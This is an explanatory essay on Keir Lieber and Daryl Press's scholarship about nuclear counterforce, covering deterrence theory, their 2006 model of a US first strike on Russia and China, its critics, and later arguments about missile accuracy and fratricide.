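# Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on counterforce: whether technology is making nuclear arsenals vulnerable

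## Nuclear deterrence and the problem of surviving a first strike, to 2006

In nuclear strategy, counterforce means attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. A counterforce attack that destroyed all, or nearly all, of those weapons before their owner could launch them would be a disarming first strike. Strategists have argued since the 1950s about whether one major nuclear power could disarm another this way, because a country whose weapons can't survive an attack can't count on them to prevent one. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, political scientists who taught at Georgetown University and Dartmouth College in 2017, have written about the question together since 2006. Their main works on it are two 2006 articles, *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* and *The End of MAD?*, the paper *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) and the book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020).

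### Why the weapons have to survive

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US military research institute, argued that owning nuclear weapons was far from enough to make this threat work, though many people in the 1950s thought it was. He took up an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that attacking the United States would be madness even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere's example assumes that the ten bombs reach their targets, but the Russians could fire a thousand missiles at each bomber. Even if the bombers were spread over ten sites, in shelters that could withstand a blast anywhere beyond the lip of the bomb crater, Wohlstetter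 put each bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million.

On this view, a state deters attack by having a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Survivability is the likelihood that enough nuclear weapons would remain after an attack to retaliate. If two rivals each have a second-strike capability against the other, they are in mutual assured destruction, or MAD. A state that could disarm any rival by striking first has what Lieber and Press call nuclear primacy.

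Outlasting the attack is only part of the job. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force:

- It has to be affordable and safe to operate in peacetime, year after year.
- It has to survive the attack.
- Someone has to make the decision to retaliate and get the order through.
- The weapons have to reach enemy territory.
- They have to get past the enemy's air and missile defenses.
- They have to destroy their targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

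An attacker can target whichever step in the victim's retaliation looks most vulnerable. A disarming strike therefore doesn't have to destroy every weapon if it also cuts the victim's communications and the attacker's defenses can stop the few weapons that are still launched.

The side that retaliates still has the advantage. Charles Glaser, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the reasons in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of essays on the nuclear theorist Robert Jervis. Thermonuclear weapons devastate huge areas, a rich country can afford thousands of them, and a modern society depends on somewhere between tens and a few hundred targets. Suppose that retaliation takes 100 warheads. A country with 1,000 loses its ability to retaliate only if the attacker destroys more than 90 percent of them. If the country has 10,000, roughly what each superpower deployed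 in the Cold War, the attacker has to destroy more than 99 percent.

Nobody has settled how many weapons are enough for deterrence, though. Craig and Amadae (2021) recall in *The myth of the nuclear revolution* that the British prime minister Harold Macmillan told President Eisenhower in 1959 that eight bombs would finish the United Kingdom. Tom Sauer, writing in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), thinks that one accurate and invulnerable weapon would be enough. A Soviet defense adviser in the 1980s set the requirement at 200 targets. The same arsenal can look safe or very vulnerable depending on which number one uses.

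### How states protect their weapons

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Lieber and Press sort the methods of protecting an arsenal from a first strike into hardening (building weapons and shelters to withstand blasts), concealment (hiding or moving weapons) and redundancy (having many weapons of different kinds). Each works only under certain conditions.

The standard form of hardening is the silo, a reinforced underground launch tube. The attacker knows where it is, so the missile inside is safe only as long as incoming warheads usually land too far away to destroy it. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which they expect half of a weapon's shots to land. They use the CEP, the warhead's power and the silo's strength to calculate a single-shot kill probability, the chance that one working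 warhead destroys its target. By Lieber and Press's figures, a warhead from a US submarine in 1985 had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. If the shots are independent, a silo survives *n* of them with probability 0.91^*n*, so it takes 25 warheads to reduce its chance of survival below 10 percent. Submarine missiles could therefore threaten cities but could not destroy a large field of silos.

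Mobile missiles give up most of this strength in exchange for movement. They depend on the enemy not knowing where they are, so they have to be out of their bases, with enough road and terrain to hide in. A mobile missile that stays in its garrison is a soft target in a known location. But Wohlstetter warned that driving convoys of nuclear missiles on European roads would raise grave questions for allied governments.

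Strategists have often considered missile submarines the nuclear forces most likely to survive a first strike, because they can hide in the ocean. But they are easy targets in port, and at sea they need quiet designs and practiced crews to avoid detection. Geography can also make them easier to find. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on deployment.

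Bombers on a runway are easy to destroy, so to survive an attack they need to be in the air already or get enough warning to take off. Wohlstetter found that many people believed a third of the US bomber force was airborne and ready for combat at all times. According to evidence given to a Senate committee in 1956, planes averaged 31 hours of flying in a 732-hour month, or about 4 percent, including planes without bombs.

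The United States keeps bombers, land-based missiles and submarines because each type of weapon fails in a different way. Lieber and Press describe this triad as insurance against losing everything in one attack. Large numbers also help because they raise the share that an attacker must destroy.

The remaining option is to launch on warning, firing missiles after an incoming attack is detected but before it lands, so that they don't have to survive it. This requires satellites or radars that can detect the attack, missiles that can fire within minutes, and a leader who can decide in the same few minutes on evidence that might be wrong. According to Lieber and Press, Soviet satellites could never reliably detect missiles from US submarines, so Soviet commanders had to rely on ground radars. The Soviets also worried about the decision to launch. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev died in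 November 1982, officers were anxious about who now had the authority to order retaliation. Austin Long, another contributor to Gavin's roundtable, describes Perimetr, the system the Soviets eventually deployed in response. Once leaders have switched it on, it can release nuclear weapons under certain conditions without further orders.

Measures like these protect an arsenal, but forces on a hair trigger also contribute to crisis instability, in which each side's fear of being struck first gives it a reason to strike or to raise its alert level.

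### American superiority and its end

Lieber and Press begin their history with a period of US primacy. In the 1950s, the United States planned to respond to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with an immediate, massive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, its Eastern European clients and China. The highest level of the US government approved these plans. Lieber and Press credit primacy with giving Washington a bargaining advantage, for example over Berlin in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

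In their 2020 book they date the end of this advantage in steps, which Craig and Amadae set out in their review:

- 1945–1949: the United States has a nuclear monopoly.
- 1950–1955: the Soviet Union has an "existential" deterrent, meaning that it has some weapons and an attacker can't be sure of getting them all.
- 1956–1960: it has a "minimum" deterrent, a small force with a better chance of hitting back.
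- 1962–1964: it has assured retaliation.
- 1965–1990: both sides have assured destruction, which is MAD.

The United States gave up its plan for a pre-emptive strike as the Soviet force grew, but it kept seeking nuclear superiority. For the rest of the Cold War, it made its missiles more accurate and put several warheads on each. It targeted Soviet command systems, sent attack submarines after Soviet missile submarines, and invested in missile defense and stealth bombers. The Soviet Union built a massive arsenal, also hoping to gain superiority. Lieber and Press wrote in 2006 that neither side came close to a first-strike capability, but that the race was not entirely irrational because both governments understood the value of primacy.

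US officials were less sure of the value of nuclear superiority. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, told colleagues in 1969 that the size of the Soviet retaliatory force would probably affect a president's resolve in a crisis. In 1974, as secretary of state, he asked in public, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" By 1979, according to NIPP (2024), a US policy institute, he had changed position again and held that American superiority had been valuable and that a looming Soviet superiority was cause for concern.

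### The theory of the nuclear revolution

Robert Jervis of Columbia University and Kenneth Waltz of Berkeley made the most developed case that superiority is worth little under MAD. They built on Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars rather than win them. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984, reissued in 2019), Jervis attacked US policy directly. He argued that destroying the enemy's forces made sense with conventional weapons because it protected one's own country, but that it protected neither side when each could destroy the other regardless.

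In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis argued that no one can win an all-out nuclear war, meaning that a country would do better to make whatever concessions would avoid it. By this standard, fighting the Second World War made sense for Britain. Although Britain came out worse off than it went in, it was better off than if it had given way to Hitler. Jervis added that nuclear destruction could come within days or hours, leaving little time to negotiate once the scale of the damage became clear. A sensible leader therefore stays away from crises that might get out of hand, even if neither side intends a nuclear war.

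In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis turned this theory into a set of predictions, which several contributors to Gavin's roundtable quote. If the theory is right, there will be peace between the superpowers and crises will be rare. Neither side will push a bargaining advantage to the limit, the status quo will be fairly easy to maintain, and political outcomes will not closely follow the nuclear or the conventional balance. These predictions assume that both sides have a second-strike capability. Jervis insisted that "MAD is a fact, not a policy", by which he meant that the superpowers were vulnerable to each other regardless of their war plans.

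It follows that arms races should be mild. Once a state can absorb a first strike and still devastate the attacker, it doesn't need more warheads, and attempts to take away the other side's second strike will fail. Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, called nuclear weapons a tremendous force for peace and argued that they offer their owners security at reasonable cost. His 1981 study had already concluded that having nuclear weapons may slow arms races, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy. Waltz was blunter about superiority than Jervis. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critique in The National Interest, quotes a later book in which Waltz wrote that if no state can be confident of disarming another, "force comparisons are irrelevant".

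A state with a secure arsenal should need allies less for its own defense, since it can deter an attack on itself without their help, but protecting its allies is harder. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first, and under MAD carrying out that promise would have been suicidal. Many US officials concluded that they needed superior forces, or at least usable limited options, to make the promise believable. Jervis disagreed, because any war in Europe might escalate whether or not anyone wanted it to, and he expected that risk to deter the Soviets without any US advantage in numbers.

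Waltz expected nuclear weapons to calm relations between almost any pair of states that had them, but Jervis thought that even mutual second-strike capability might not keep the peace if one side found the status quo intolerable.

### Why the Cold War was a puzzle

The record fits about half of this. In crises, leaders were cautious. Craig and Amadae point out that the United States made major concessions over Berlin and Cuba when its nuclear superiority was massive, and that after Cuba both sides avoided direct showdowns. But both governments kept buying weapons as if an advantage were worth having. Caitlin Talmadge, in Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), *Roundtable XXIII-11*, asks why the arms race continued through the 1970s if mutual vulnerability had made it futile.

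Jervis's own explanation was that officials were applying ideas from before the nuclear age to weapons that had made those ideas obsolete, a mistake he called "conventionalization." Some of their beliefs were also self-reinforcing. A planner who saw no military use in superiority might still want it because he thought the Soviets believed it mattered.

This is a problem for the theory, which was supposed to describe how states behave as well as how they should. James Schlesinger, the US defense secretary in the mid-1970s, had already argued that if the balance was as robast as his critics said, his new nuclear options couldn't upset it or set off an arms race. If imbalances did matter, he said, the critics had to explain how they would respond to the Soviet build-up. Thirty years after his book, Jervis acknowledged that he hadn't given the problem his full attention, partly because he was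 trying to change US policy and dwelling on how officials rejected the theory would have made that harder.

Another explanation is that the armed services and the arms industry drove the race. Brendan Green, whose book *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) is the subject of Talmadge's roundtable, went through some 20,000 pages of archival documents and found little evidence for this. He repeatedly found evidence that civilian leaders were responsible. Glaser thinks Green underestimates the military's influence, but he also calls the steady civilian support for counterforce an unsolved puzzle. Craig and Amadae warn against assuming that a policy must be rational because a government sticks to it. The United States refused to recognize communist China for thirty years, and few historians now defend that as strategy. The warning is fair, but the example shows only that a government can persist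 in a mistake for decades, not that the arms race was a mistake.

Second strikes may also have been less secure than Jervis and Waltz supposed, a possibility that Lieber and Press went on to develop. Much of the best evidence, which Long collects, became public only after 2006. A secret US review, declassified in 2015, judged that the Soviet force of the late 1970s, with over 7,000 strategic weapons, was "highly vulnerable" to a surprise attack. The Soviet adviser who set the requirement at 200 targets calculated that the land-based missile force could hit only 80 in retaliation. These fears and estimates came from officials whose job was to assume the worst, and they don't prove that an American strike would have worked. As Jervis noted, US planners had to be pessimistic about their own attack and couldn't assume that their sensors and weapons would perform as designed.

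Even so, Jervis conceded that he and Waltz had "simply assumed" that missiles, bombers and submarines gave both sides secure forces that they could easily keep, and that this was not true for the Soviet Union at least. He still held to the theory, replying that leaders on both sides had dealt with each other on the premise that all-out war would be an unimaginable disaster, whatever their engineers were building.

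## 2006: a model of a US first strike on Russia, and the replies

In the spring of 2006, Lieber and Press wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the age of MAD was nearing its end. They argued that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China with a first strike, and they thought it could already destroy China's. "The End of MAD?", a longer article in *International Security*, set out the model behind this claim. In its summary, Lieber and Press wrote, slightly more cautiously, that the United States "could conceivably" disarm both countries.

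Much of the change was on the Russian side. Since the last days of the Soviet Union, Russia had lost 39 percent of its long-range bombers, 58 percent of its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and 80 percent of its missile submarines. The remaining forces were seldom ready. Missile submarines made 60 patrols in 1990 but only about two a year after 2000, so on most days all nine were in port. Mobile missiles rarely left their garrisons. The radar network had a gap facing the Pacific, and Lieber and Press thought that if US submarines fired from that direction, Russian leaders probably wouldn't know until the warheads exploded.

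Meanwhile the United States had made its forces more lethal. The navy had put the more accurate Trident II missile on its submarines, often with a more powerful warhead. The air force was moving warheads from its retired MX missiles to the older Minuteman, whose guidance it had improved to match the MX's. China had hardly modernized its nuclear forces.

The percentages for Russia are weaker evidence than they seem. Pavel Podvig, a Russian analyst of nuclear forces, pointed out in *Open to question* (2006) that the United States had also cut its bombers by 66 percent, its ICBMs by 50 percent and its missile submarines by more than 50 percent. Lieber and Press replied that the smaller US force was in many ways deadlier and had far fewer Russian targets to destroy. Comparing US weapons with Russian targets is what matters for a first strike, but the result depends on how well the weapons work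 and where the targets are.

### How the model worked

In the model, the United States attacks without warning on an ordinary day, with Russia's submarines in port, its bombers on a few runways and its mobile missiles in garrison. Lieber and Press counted 799 targets and assigned 2,890 nuclear weapons to them, an average of 3.6 each. James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School cites these figures in the exchange of letters that *International Security* published the following winter (Lantis and colleagues).

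Lieber and Press assigned the most accurate US weapons to the hardest targets, and the fastest-arriving ones to the Russian forces that could react most quickly. They also aimed at least one submarine warhead or stealthy cruise missile at each Russian weapon system, because Russia would have the most trouble detecting these weapons. They thought the real US plan would be more effective than theirs, since it might begin by attacking Russia's command posts and radars. But their result depends heavily on the assumption that Russia couldn't launch its missiles before the first warheads landed.

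The simulated attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and ICBM. Lieber and Press reported that it would still do so if US weapons were 20 percent less accurate than they had assumed, or only 70 percent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder. They added that a real attack would involve many uncertainties and that their result didn't mean one was likely.

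Lieber and Press also argued that a modest missile defense might stop the few Russian missiles that survived a first strike. A full Russian salvo would overwhelm any defense the United States might plausibly build, but a devastated force would have few warheads and decoys left.

Wirtz, drawing on a Cold War study of attacks on Soviet forces, estimated that the strike would kill or injure roughly 25 million Russians.

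### The arithmetic of destroying every silo

Lieber and Press used what they called the standard unclassified formulas. In one common version of the formula for kill probability, the first step gives the lethal radius, the distance within which the blast destroys the silo:

lethal radius (nautical miles) = 2.62 × (yield in megatons / hardness in psi)^(1/3)

Hardness is the blast pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi), that destroys the silo. The second step compares the lethal radius with the CEP, in the same units:

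single-shot kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)^2)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the warhead has an even chance of destroying the silo. Accuracy matters more than yield, because halving the CEP raises the kill probability as much as doubling the lethal radius, which takes eight times the yield.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and aren't Lieber and Press's. A 100-kiloton warhead has a lethal radius of about 156 meters against a silo that can withstand 3,000 psi. With a CEP of 90 meters, the kill probability is about 0.88. Increasing the CEP to 135 meters lowers it to about 0.60.

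If only 80 percent of warheads work, the chance that any given warhead destroys its silo is 0.70 in the accurate case and 0.48 in the other. If the attacker sends three warheads at each silo and their failures are independent, about 3 silos in 100 survive in the accurate case and 14 in 100 in the other.

The same calculation shows what Lieber and Press's three tests would do to this example, separately and together:

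| Change to the example | Silos surviving out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (CEP 90 m, 80 percent reliability, 3,000 psi) | 3 |
| CEP 20 percent worse | 6 |
| Reliability 70 percent | 6 |
| Silos 50 percent harder | 5 |
| All three at once | 15 |
| CEP 50 percent worse, nothing else changed | 14 |

Even with no changes to the model's assumptions, an attack expected to destroy 97 percent of the 100 silos has only about a 7 percent chance of destroying them all. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the attacker needs six warheads per silo if their CEP is 90 meters, or eleven if it is 135 meters. Extra warheads would help less if all those aimed at a silo shared a fault.

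Errors of this size are plausible. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (2001), by the American environmental group NRDC, gave a CEP of 91 meters for the MX but a range of 130 to 183 meters for the Trident II. In *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (2006), Bruce Blair and Chen Yali argued that public estimates of accuracy vary by 30 percent or more and that Lieber and Press had used optimistic ones. If the starting figure was too optimistic and accuracy dropped another 20 percent in wartime, the total error could reach 40 or 50 percent.

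A larger warhead can miss by more and still destroy a silo. With 450-kiloton warheads instead of 100-kiloton ones, fewer than 1 silo in 100 survives at a CEP of 90 meters, and about 2 in 100 survive at 135 meters. But NRDC counted only 384 warheads of that size on US submarine missiles, against 3,072 of the 100-kiloton type. Wirtz complained that the model relied on weapons working perfectly. Lieber and Press replied that they had tested it extensively with different assumptions about weapon accuracy and reliability. They had, so Wirtz was wrong on this point. Blair and Chen object that the tests didn't go far enough.

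### Whether Russia would be caught off guard

Podvig objected mainly to the idea that Russia might not notice the attack. He called this "simply impossible", because missiles from the Pacific couldn't reach all the targets that a first strike would have to destroy. When he simulated the flights, Russian radars detected almost all the missiles. Even one that passed through the gap in radar coverage on its way to the ICBM base at Dombarovskiy would come into view of another radar about 12 minutes before impact.

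Lieber and Press weren't convinced that the gap was so narrow. They also replied that it didn't need to be wide, because submarines in the Pacific could attack targets east of Moscow and leave western Russia to stealth bombers and cruise missiles. They also argued that Russian leaders distrusted their own warning system too much to launch based on its warnings.

Blair and Chen thought the alarm would sound "early and loudly" in a full-scale attack, but they conceded that Russia couldn't rely on launch on warning. From 1992 the United States deployed submarine missiles that could destroy hardened targets and arrive before Russia could finish deciding to fire. Lieber and Press were therefore reasonable to assume that Russia would have to absorb the attack, even if they were wrong about the radar gap. But a US president couldn't safely count on this, because Blair and Chen estimated that the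 missiles would arrive only a few seconds to a few minutes before Russia could finish deciding.

The mobile missiles are a harder problem for the model. Russia had 291 SS-25s, based at 40 garrisons. Lieber and Press assumed that all of them were in garrison, or that US satellites had located the nine or so that weren't. Their evidence came from interviews with a few experts, who said that at times there were apparently no mobile missiles on patrol. Podvig thought that very little was known about the patrols and that assuming there were none was a stretch.

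Blair and Chen had also interviewed experts, including some with access to intelligence, who said that at least one regiment of SS-25s, and often two, was usually in the field. Each regiment has nine missiles, so 9 to 18 would be outside the garrisons on a normal day. Nobody outside government could check either set of interviews, but Lieber and Press have the greater burden of proof, because their result would not hold if satellites missed even one regiment.

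Blair and Chen also pointed out that US bombers normally sat unarmed, with their bombs and cruise missiles in storage. Getting the first bombers ready would take at least 12 hours, and most of the force would take about three days. The US would have to prepare crews, refueling tankers and communications without Russia noticing, possibly during a crisis in which Russian intelligence was looking for these signs. Blair and Chen concluded that between a handful and tens of Russian mobile weapons would survive. They thought this was enough to deter an unprovoked attack, though Lieber and Press dispute how much deterrence a few weapons provide.

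Wirtz argued against the surprise scenario. The United States might be able to disarm Russia in peacetime, but it would have no reason to. A crisis might give it a reason, but by then Russia would probably have sent submarines to sea and moved mobile missiles out of their garrisons, so the United States could no longer disarm it.

Lieber and Press agreed that a surprise attack was very unlikely. They had modeled a surprise attack against Russia because Russia was the hardest case, and they couldn't imagine a US-Russian crisis in the near future serious enough for nuclear threats. But they doubted that Russia would leave its forces exposed in the meantime, particularly after the German surprise attack of 1941. In their reply in Lantis and colleagues, they also warned that dispersing forces might stop protecting them. Russian submarine crews were losing the skills they needed to evade pursuit,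 and US methods of tracking submarines and mobile missiles were improving.

Dispersing the weapons is also dangerous, because a country moving its missiles into the field may look to the United States like a country about to fire them, which would tempt Washington to strike first. Lieber and Press feared this kind of crisis instability most in a conflict with China. Blair and Chen accepted that dispersal would be dangerous, but they objected that Lieber and Press treated every step in a crisis as destabilizing. They argued that if Russia got its missiles out safely, it would have a survivable force again and the crisis would calm down somewhat. Both points hold, because the dangerous period is the hours in which the missiles are leaving. Russia therefore has a good reason to keep some of them out all the time.

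### China's 18 missiles

The weaknesses in the model of a strike on Russia mattered much less for a strike on China. By the unclassified US estimates that Lieber and Press used, China's entire intercontinental force was 18 ICBMs in fixed positions, each with one warhead. The missiles were kept unfueled, with their warheads in storage. Fueling took about two hours, and the fuel corroded the missiles after 24 hours. China had no working missile submarine and no advanced warning system, so a US first strike could succeed even if China had already gone on alert.

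Some analysts thought China might protect its missiles with decoy silos. Lieber and Press calculated that China would need nearly a thousand of them to be as hard to attack as Russia, and they saw no sign of decoys on that scale. They also doubted that the DF-31, a mobile missile China had been developing since the 1980s, would help much. With a range of about 8,000 kilometers, it could reach the contiguous United States only from China's far northeast, where mountains left few good roads to hide it on. They forecast that the United States would be able to keep its first-strike capability against China for "a decade or more". In their later reply, they said China would remain vulnerable until it had a robust force of the longer-range DF-31A.

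Few critics disputed the count, but Blair and Chen questioned whether it mattered to Beijing. China had lived with a far worse imbalance for four decades, under threats from both superpowers, and had chosen to keep its arsenal small. In their account, Chinese leaders didn't think anyone could use nuclear superiority to exert political pressure. They worried more about accurate conventional weapons, which the United States might use against Chinese missiles without breaking the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

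Lieber and Press replied to a similar argument from Tom Sauer. They wrote that China had built its small force against the Soviet Union, and that US counterforce in 2006 was far more capable than Soviet counterforce had been. By that reasoning, China's past restraint was weak evidence of what it would do next.

### Whether Washington wanted primacy

Lieber and Press also argued that the United States was pursuing primacy on purpose, and they based this largely on its weapons programs. The navy was giving its 100-kiloton submarine warhead a new fuse so that it could explode at or near the ground, which is the best way to destroy a silo. They argued that the upgrade couldn't be meant for terrorists in caves, because the United States already had over a thousand warheads for such targets and the program would add about a thousand more. Stealth bombers had new equipment for flying very low, which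 is risky and made sense only against air defenses as good as Russia's. And since most of these programs were inexpensive improvements to existing weapons, they didn't seem to be the result of the armed services competing for money.

*Nuclear Exchange* (2006), by Flory, Payne and colleagues, answered the article in *Foreign Affairs*. Blair and Chen summarize the exchange. The Pentagon opened its reply by saying that the article "contains so many errors" that the department had to correct the record. Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, called the claim about intent an erroneous inference. He cited deep cuts in the US arsenal and a long-standing policy of deterring attack by threatening retaliation. Keith Payne, a former senior defense official, pointed to two choices that fit poorly with a plan to win a nuclear war: retiring the MX, the best US weapon against silos, and leaving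 American cities almost undefended.

Lieber and Press replied that the upgrades went beyond what simple deterrence required. Declassified documents also showed that US planners still had first-strike options in 1969, including some that they might have used in a surprise attack. Lieber and Press expected later files to show the same.

Blair and Chen thought both sides were confusing striking first with disarming the enemy completely. US war plans included options for striking first, at least until the late 1980s. But planners aimed to destroy 70 to 90 percent of the targets in each category, and generally thought 100 percent was out of reach. Even that took enormous numbers of weapons. In 1991 the plan assigned 69 warheads to a single radar north of Moscow. US forces couldn't reach that level of destruction after absorbing a Soviet attack, so they had to fire first or launch on warning.

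This is better evidence than the weapons. A military that wants to destroy 80 percent of an enemy's forces will buy many of the same accurate warheads as one that wants to destroy all of them, so we can't infer Washington's goal from the new fuse. Official language doesn't settle the question either. *Counterforce Revisited* quotes the Bush administration's review of nuclear policy, which described adjusting US forces to the new relationship with Russia as a step away from "the Cold War policy of mutual vulnerability". But the same review made Russia a smaller factor in planning US forces.

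Sauer had a different explanation, bureaucratic politics. In 1993 and 1994, he wrote, mid-level Pentagon officials resisted the defense secretary's attempt to cut the arsenal drastically, and the White House let them win. Jeffrey Lantis, a political scientist at the College of Wooster, agreed that recent policy was deliberate but attributed it to the Bush administration in particular. Lieber and Press answered that every administration had sought better counterforce weapons. Podvig also rejected the claim about intent, but he thought the capability was real, and dangerous whether or not anyone had planned it.

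### Leverage, and the reaction in Moscow

Lantis mainly asked what primacy was good for. He wrote that the United States already had it over Iraq, Iran and North Korea but had gained very little from it (Lantis and colleagues). Iran and North Korea continued their nuclear programs, and in the months before the 2003 invasion, Saddam Hussein was still confident that the United States wouldn't dare attack.

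Lieber and Press replied that these cases mostly involved secondary American interests, and that primacy would matter more in a crisis over vital ones. For example, they suggested that in a war over Taiwan, US officials might privately warn China that putting its nuclear forces on alert could trigger an immediate disarming strike. This might keep those forces out of the war while the United States defended Taiwan with conventional weapons. They admitted that this would be very risky. As historical evidence they cited the crises over Berlin and Cuba, but Craig and Amadae drew the opposite conclusion from the same crises.

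Lieber and Press wrote that the benefits of nuclear primacy might exceed its risks if the United States insisted on global preeminence, but that the risks would outweigh the benefits under a more restrained foreign policy, which Press favored. They warned that Russia and China might build more weapons, keep them at higher levels of alert, adopt hair-trigger policies or hand control to lower-level commanders, and that any of this could make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

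The article caused an uproar in Russia. Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister, attacked it in the *Financial Times* as a dangerous game. Ivan Safranchuk, a Russian nuclear analyst, writes in *Beyond MAD* (2006) that Gaidar worried the article would undermine liberal, pro-Western forces in Russia. Sergey Karaganov, a prominent strategist, suspected that it was meant to provoke Russia into wasting money on weapons. Retired general Leonid Ivashov said US primacy was a fiction for now but might become real if Russia kept underfunding its defenses. President Vladimir Putin promised to raise defense spending to counter it, according to Lieber and Press. They told Gaidar that he was blaming the messenger and hadn't rebutted their main claims.

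Safranchuk didn't believe that primacy had arrived either, but he took the possibility seriously. He argued that no government would choose to leave its people open to destruction, so the United States would accept MAD only as long as Russia forced it to. If the United States did achieve primacy, Russia would build up its forces until MAD returned.

Blair and Chen thought the evidence already counted against these fears. Russia's forces had collapsed in the early 1990s, so if primacy led to arms races and unstable crises, some should have occurred by 2006, and none had. This is a reasonable objection to the predictions, though Russia was poor in those years and had no serious confrontation with the United States that would have tested them.

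Press expected Russia to respond with restraint, whatever its politicians said, and China to respond much more vigorously. Blair and Chen expected China to modernize its missiles so that more would survive, but didn't expect American primacy to push it into a rushed build-up. China's arsenal later grew, but that alone doesn't show whether American primacy was the reason.

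## 2007 to 2019: the argument from accuracy and remote sensing, and how it has been tested

Ten years after their 2006 articles, Lieber and Press said that the US-Russian balance had never been their main point. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) argues that better guidance, better sensors and smaller arsenals make any country's nuclear forces easier to destroy. The guidance technology is within reach of Russia, China and Pakistan too.

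Lieber and Press also revised their claim about US intentions. In 2006 they had said that Washington seemed to want nuclear primacy. After a decade of talking to officials and officers, they said it wanted "strategic primacy", the ability to defeat an enemy's nuclear forces and other weapons of mass destruction by any means, including missile defense, submarine hunting, cyberattacks and conventional strikes. As evidence they cited the Pentagon's open work on "defeating WMD", which they considered the same goal under a more reassuring name. This claim is easier to defend than the 2006 claim because it doesn't rest on guesses about the purpose of a fuse. It is also smaller, since an official who wants to destroy North Korea's weapons in a war needn't expect to disarm Russia.

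In the restatement, Lieber and Press answer more fully Lantis's question about what primacy is good for. They expected the United States to fight conventional wars against weaker nuclear states. Leaders who lose conventional wars against the United States often end up in prison or dead, as Manuel Noriega, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi did, so a losing leader might use a nuclear weapon to force a ceasefire. NATO had planned to use nuclear weapons in much the same way against a Soviet invasion. Counterforce weapons might discourage a losing leader from using a nuclear weapon, or limit the damage if one did.

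Critics replied that accurate conventional weapons could destroy the same targets, but Lieber and Press disagreed. The most powerful US conventional bomb, the GBU-57, has a yield equal to 3 to 5 tons of TNT. The lowest setting on the B61 nuclear bomb is about 300 tons, so its destructive radius is about 4.5 times as large. A conventional bomb has to hit a hardened target directly, and jamming or bad weather can spoil its aim. The nuclear bomb's larger radius also helps against a mobile launcher that has moved since it was last seen.

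Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, suggests that conventional weapons may still be a greater long-run threat to nuclear arsenals than nuclear weapons are. In past crises, governments that considered attacking a rival's nuclear arsenal strongly preferred to use conventional weapons. A leader may be more willing to use them even if they are less reliable against each target.

### Accuracy against hardened targets

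In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) used the same kind of formulas as in 2006 to compare US missiles across three decades. In 1985, a Minuteman III warhead had about a 54 percent chance of destroying a silo hardened to 3,000 psi. By 2017, better guidance had reportedly reduced the missile's CEP from 183 to 120 meters, and the chance exceeded 74 percent. For submarine warheads, the chance rose from 9 percent to 80 percent with the W88, the navy's 455-kiloton warhead. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, Lieber and Press put the submarine figure at about 90 percent. The difference probably comes from reliability. For the 80 percent figure, they assumed that a fifth of missiles malfunction, but they think modern ones work more than 90 percent of the time.

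Cold War planners gained little from sending more than two warheads at each silo to make up for failures, because of fratricide, in which one incoming warhead destroys or deflects another. Warheads aimed at the same silo have to arrive at least 3 to 5 seconds apart, or the first explosion may destroy the next warhead. But an explosion near the ground throws up debris, which forms a dust cloud after 6 to 8 seconds and takes about 20 minutes to settle. A warhead travels so fast that even small particles can destroy it, so a third or fourth warhead would probably arrive too late to avoid the cloud.

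The dust matters only if the warhead that raised it missed, because a hit destroys the silo and a warhead whose missile malfunctions usually doesn't explode near the target. By Lieber and Press's figures, about 26 percent of Minuteman warheads would have missed in 1985 and about 6 percent in 2017. For the W88, the share is close to zero. They conclude that planners can now aim three or more warheads at one silo.

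This solution works only if missiles are as accurate in wartime as estimated. If they aren't, more of them will miss, and the dust will block the extra warheads the attacker then needs. Leitenberg (2026), in a study of US counterforce that deals largely with the Cold War, lists fratricide, reliability and bias among the constraints on such a capability. Bias is an error that shifts all of a missile's shots in the same direction, and CEP calculations omit it when they assume that shots scatter evenly around the aim point.

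Lieber and Press also point to two other improvements. If a missile fails early in flight, its operators can assign its target to a reserve missile within minutes. The United States installed this capability at its ICBM launch centers in the 1990s and on its submarines in the early 2000s. Lieber and Press don't know whether US war plans fully use it. Planners would have to leave a gap later in the attack schedule for the replacement warheads, and perhaps send them on higher trajectories to avoid dust from earlier explosions.

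The other improvement is a new fuse for the W76, the navy's smaller submarine warhead. An altimeter measures how far the warhead has strayed from its expected path. If the warhead is going to fly past the target, the fuse sets it off higher up, before it goes too far. If the warhead is going to fall short, the fuse lets it travel farther before exploding. This closes about half the gap in effectiveness between the W76 and the larger W88. Since the navy had 768 W76s and 384 W88s in 2016, the fuse roughly triples the number of submarine warheads that can threaten hard targets.

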